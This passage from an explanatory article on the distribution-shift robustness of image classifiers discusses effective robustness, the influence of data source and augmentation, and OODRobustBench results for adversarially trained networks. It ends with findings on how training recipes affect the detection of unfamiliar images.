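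The same problem affects augmentation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that extra data adds 3 points of effective robustness and augmentation adds none. If 8 of 10 augmented networks used extra data but only 2 of 10 others did, the averages would be 2.4 and 0.6 points, and augmentation would appear to add 1.8 points. Effective robustness does not correct for this, because it adjusts only for accuracy on the standard test set.

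Model size and the amount of data from a single source seem to have little effect on effective robustness. When Taori and colleagues trained on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet, accuracy fell but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 stayed the same. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that networks stayed close to a common line across different architectures, training set sizes and training durations. They found such lines for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 variants, satellite images and the iWildCam animal photographs.

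The source of the data seems to matter much more. CLIP, which was pretrained on captioned images, is far more robust than networks trained on ImageNet alone, but it differs from them in many ways. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports experiments that tested these differences separately. They ruled out training set size, the use of language and the form of the loss as the main explanations. Training on images from a different source changed robustness substantially. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of published networks, because the experimenters chose which factor to change.

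The measured benefit of augmentation also depends on pretraining. *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness* (2022) reports that ordinary training with augmentation is a strong baseline if it starts from a suitable pretrained network. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues found targeted augmentation much less helpful for CLIP than for smaller networks. The same augmentation can therefore look essential or nearly useless, depending on whether a comparison covers small networks or well-pretrained ones.

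### When the line slopes the wrong way

More accurate networks are not guaranteed to do better under shift. Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations between accuracy before and after the shift on some CIFAR-10 corruptions and on Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy data combined with features irrelevant to the label can be enough to make the correlation negative. They prove a lower bound on linear classifiers' error after the shift under these conditions, and note that spurious features can produce the same pattern.

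In the earlier model with one core and one spurious feature, putting more weight on the spurious feature, up to a point, raises a classifier's accuracy on the training distribution but lowers it on balanced data. A line fitted to such classifiers therefore slopes downward. The classifier that ignores the spurious feature is the most accurate of them on balanced data, but its effective robustness is about zero because it lies near one end of the line. When the line slopes downward, relative robustness is a more useful measure than effective robustness.

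The severity of a shift can also change how networks rank. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) reports that one network's advantage over another can disappear when the same shift is slightly stronger. Large pretrained networks have the same weakness. Averaging over several severities is better than testing at one, but the average can still hide the severity at which a network fails.

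### Controlling the kind of shift

In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) avoided many of these problems by training the networks themselves. They compared 19 methods on six image datasets and trained more than 85,000 networks, with five random seeds for each setting. Except when comparing architectures, they used an 18-layer network for the simpler datasets and a 50-layer one for animal photographs and tissue images.

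Each dataset had a label to predict and one other attribute that should not matter. Suppose the label is an object's shape and the other attribute is its colour. Wiles and colleagues created three shifts:

- Spurious correlation: most training examples of a given shape have the same colour.
- Low-data drift: one colour is rare in training.
- Unseen data: one colour is absent from training.

In the test data, the intended distribution had every combination of shape and colour equally often.

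Under spurious correlation, the best method on average was a learned augmentation, which trains a second network, CycleGAN, to change the irrelevant attribute in an image without changing anything else. This is close to the ideal augmentation of the linear theory, but it requires the developer to know the irrelevant attribute and have labels for it.

Pretraining on ImageNet was best on average when one attribute value was rare. When the value was absent, pretraining and standard ImageNet augmentation had the best typical ranks. The best method again varied between datasets. Pretraining was best on the artificial images, but on tissue images the best was augmentation or DANN, a method that trains the network so that the irrelevant attribute cannot be predicted from its features.

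Heuristic augmentations, which a developer specifies by hand, helped when they imitated the attribute that changed. Random colour changes were essential on two sets of artificial images but harmful on tissue images. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues' stain augmentation did well on the same tissue images, whereas generic colour changes can produce colours that no laboratory's staining would. These results support designing an augmentation around the specific shift and not judging it by its general type.

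Heuristic augmentation did poorly as the training set shrank, although Chen, Dobriban and Lee's theory suggests that augmentation should help most when data are scarce. They assume that altered images have nearly the same distribution as the originals, which is probably untrue of several augmentations in this comparison.

Wiles and colleagues conclude that augmentation and pretraining bring large gains in many cases, which sounds more optimistic than Taori and colleagues' conclusion. Two differences in method explain much of the gap. Wiles and colleagues measure the change from a baseline network without correcting for ordinary accuracy, so they would count the augmented network in the invented example as a success. They also create shifts in a single known attribute, which an augmentation can imitate much more easily than the many small differences between two collections of photographs.

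Their results agree better with DomainBed than their summary suggests, since specialised objectives for new domains rarely did much better than heuristic augmentation.

The comparison includes no adversarial training with norm-bounded perturbations. It also omits AugMix's consistency penalty, so AugMix may rank lower than the full method would.

### Hundreds of adversarially trained networks

In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 706 networks on four natural shifts and 15 corruptions at five severities, then gave the natural average and the corruption average equal weight. Nearly all the networks had adversarial training: 396 on CIFAR-10 with a max-norm radius of 8/255, 239 on CIFAR-10 with a 2-norm radius of 0.5, and 56 on ImageNet with a max-norm radius of 4/255.

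They mainly study adversarial robustness on shifted data, meaning accuracy on attacked images from a new distribution. For the CIFAR-10 networks trained against max-norm attacks, accuracy under attack averaged 18 points lower on shifted images than on ordinary test images. They also report accuracy on the same shifted images without an attack.

Li and colleagues compared models' adversarial robustness on the ordinary test set with their accuracy on unattacked shifted images. They found no evident correlation on CIFAR-10 and only a weak one on ImageNet. The table shows some of the contrasts on CIFAR-10.

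| Training | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, shifted images | Effective robustness | Adversarial robustness, ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-norm adversarial, 18 layers | 83.4% | 64.6% | −1.1 | 49.4% |
| Adversarial changes of colour, 50 layers | 93.4% | 78.0% | +2.8 | 8.5% |
| Adversarial spatial distortion, 50 layers | 86.2% | 66.8% | −1.6 | 0.1% |
| PLAT, 18 layers | 94.7% | 80.3% | +4.0 | 0.1% |
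| CARD-Deck | 96.5% | 83.5% | +5.4 | 1.0% |

PLAT, a method from Kireev and colleagues, measures perturbations by their effect on a network's internal activations. CARD-Deck uses compressed networks and led a public ranking for corrupted images. Both do best on shifted images but have almost no robustness to max-norm adversarial attacks, so ranking models by performance on shifted images nearly reverses their ranking by adversarial robustness.

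A system that combines two large networks scored high on both, reaching 79.0% on shifted images and 69.5% on ordinary images under attack. It is much larger than the 18-layer networks in the table, so its lead does not show that its training method is better.

Li and colleagues' effective robustness figures are not comparable with those of Taori and colleagues. Li and colleagues fit a straight line to raw accuracies, which the published figures imply is about $0.95x-13.5$. Their collection also consists almost entirely of adversarially trained networks, so a score of zero appears to mean that a network is typical of that group rather than of ordinary networks. A score of −1.1 therefore does not show that max-norm adversarial training is worse than ordinary training.

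Architecture and size also complicate the ImageNet results. Two adversarially trained networks had almost the same accuracy on ordinary images, 73.0% for a mid-sized vision transformer and 72.7% for a small convolutional network, but scored 42.4% and 38.2% on shifted images. If the two had used different augmentations, a reader could easily have mistakenly credited the augmentation with the four-point gap on shifted images.

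Adversarial training made accuracy under corruption easier to predict from ordinary accuracy. For Gaussian noise, ordinary accuracy explained almost none of the variation in noisy accuracy among ordinary networks but 84% of it among adversarially trained ones. Li and colleagues suggest that noise damages ordinary networks to very different degrees and that adversarial training reduces these differences. Part of the contrast may come from the calculation, since they took the figures for ordinary networks from Miller and colleagues, who transformed the accuracies before fitting the line.

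### Detecting unfamiliar images

All the comparisons so far use test images that belong to one of the training classes. A deployed network may also receive images that belong to none of them, such as a handwritten digit sent to a network that recognises animals and household objects. None of the network's possible labels is correct for such an image, so accuracy is undefined. A detector has to flag the image as unfamiliar, usually by computing a score from the network's outputs or internal features.

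Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, studied how a network's training affects the detection of unfamiliar images. They tested 21 detectors on 56 networks with eight sets of unfamiliar images. Every network had the same 50-layer architecture and was trained on ImageNet, so differences in size and data do not confound the comparison. The training methods included adversarial training, many augmentations and modern recipes that combine several techniques. They measured performance as the probability that a detector gives a random familiar image a higher score than a random unfamiliar one.

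Detection improved with accuracy up to about 76%, the level of the original training recipe, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Most networks in this range were adversarially trained, so the rise may largely reflect large perturbation radii lowering both accuracy and detection. Above 76%, detection declined slightly as accuracy rose, with a correlation of only −0.08. More accurate networks in this range are therefore not reliably worse at detection, but a developer can't expect a recipe that improves accuracy to improve detection as well.

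Krumpl and colleagues found that strong regularisation, including mixup, compresses a network's internal features and narrows the range of its highest outputs, so the features and outputs for familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. Mixup discourages extreme confidence, which may help classification but removes information that a confidence-based detector needs.

The choice of detector matters as much as the training recipe. The particular pairing of network and detector explained 21% of the variation in detection scores, more than either explained alone. The simplest detector uses the network's highest predicted probability. It scored 90.7% when the network classified the familiar images correctly, but only 67.7% when the network misclassified them, because this detector mistakes difficult images for unfamiliar ones. GRAM, which uses statistics from many layers, scored 89.7% in both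 cases.
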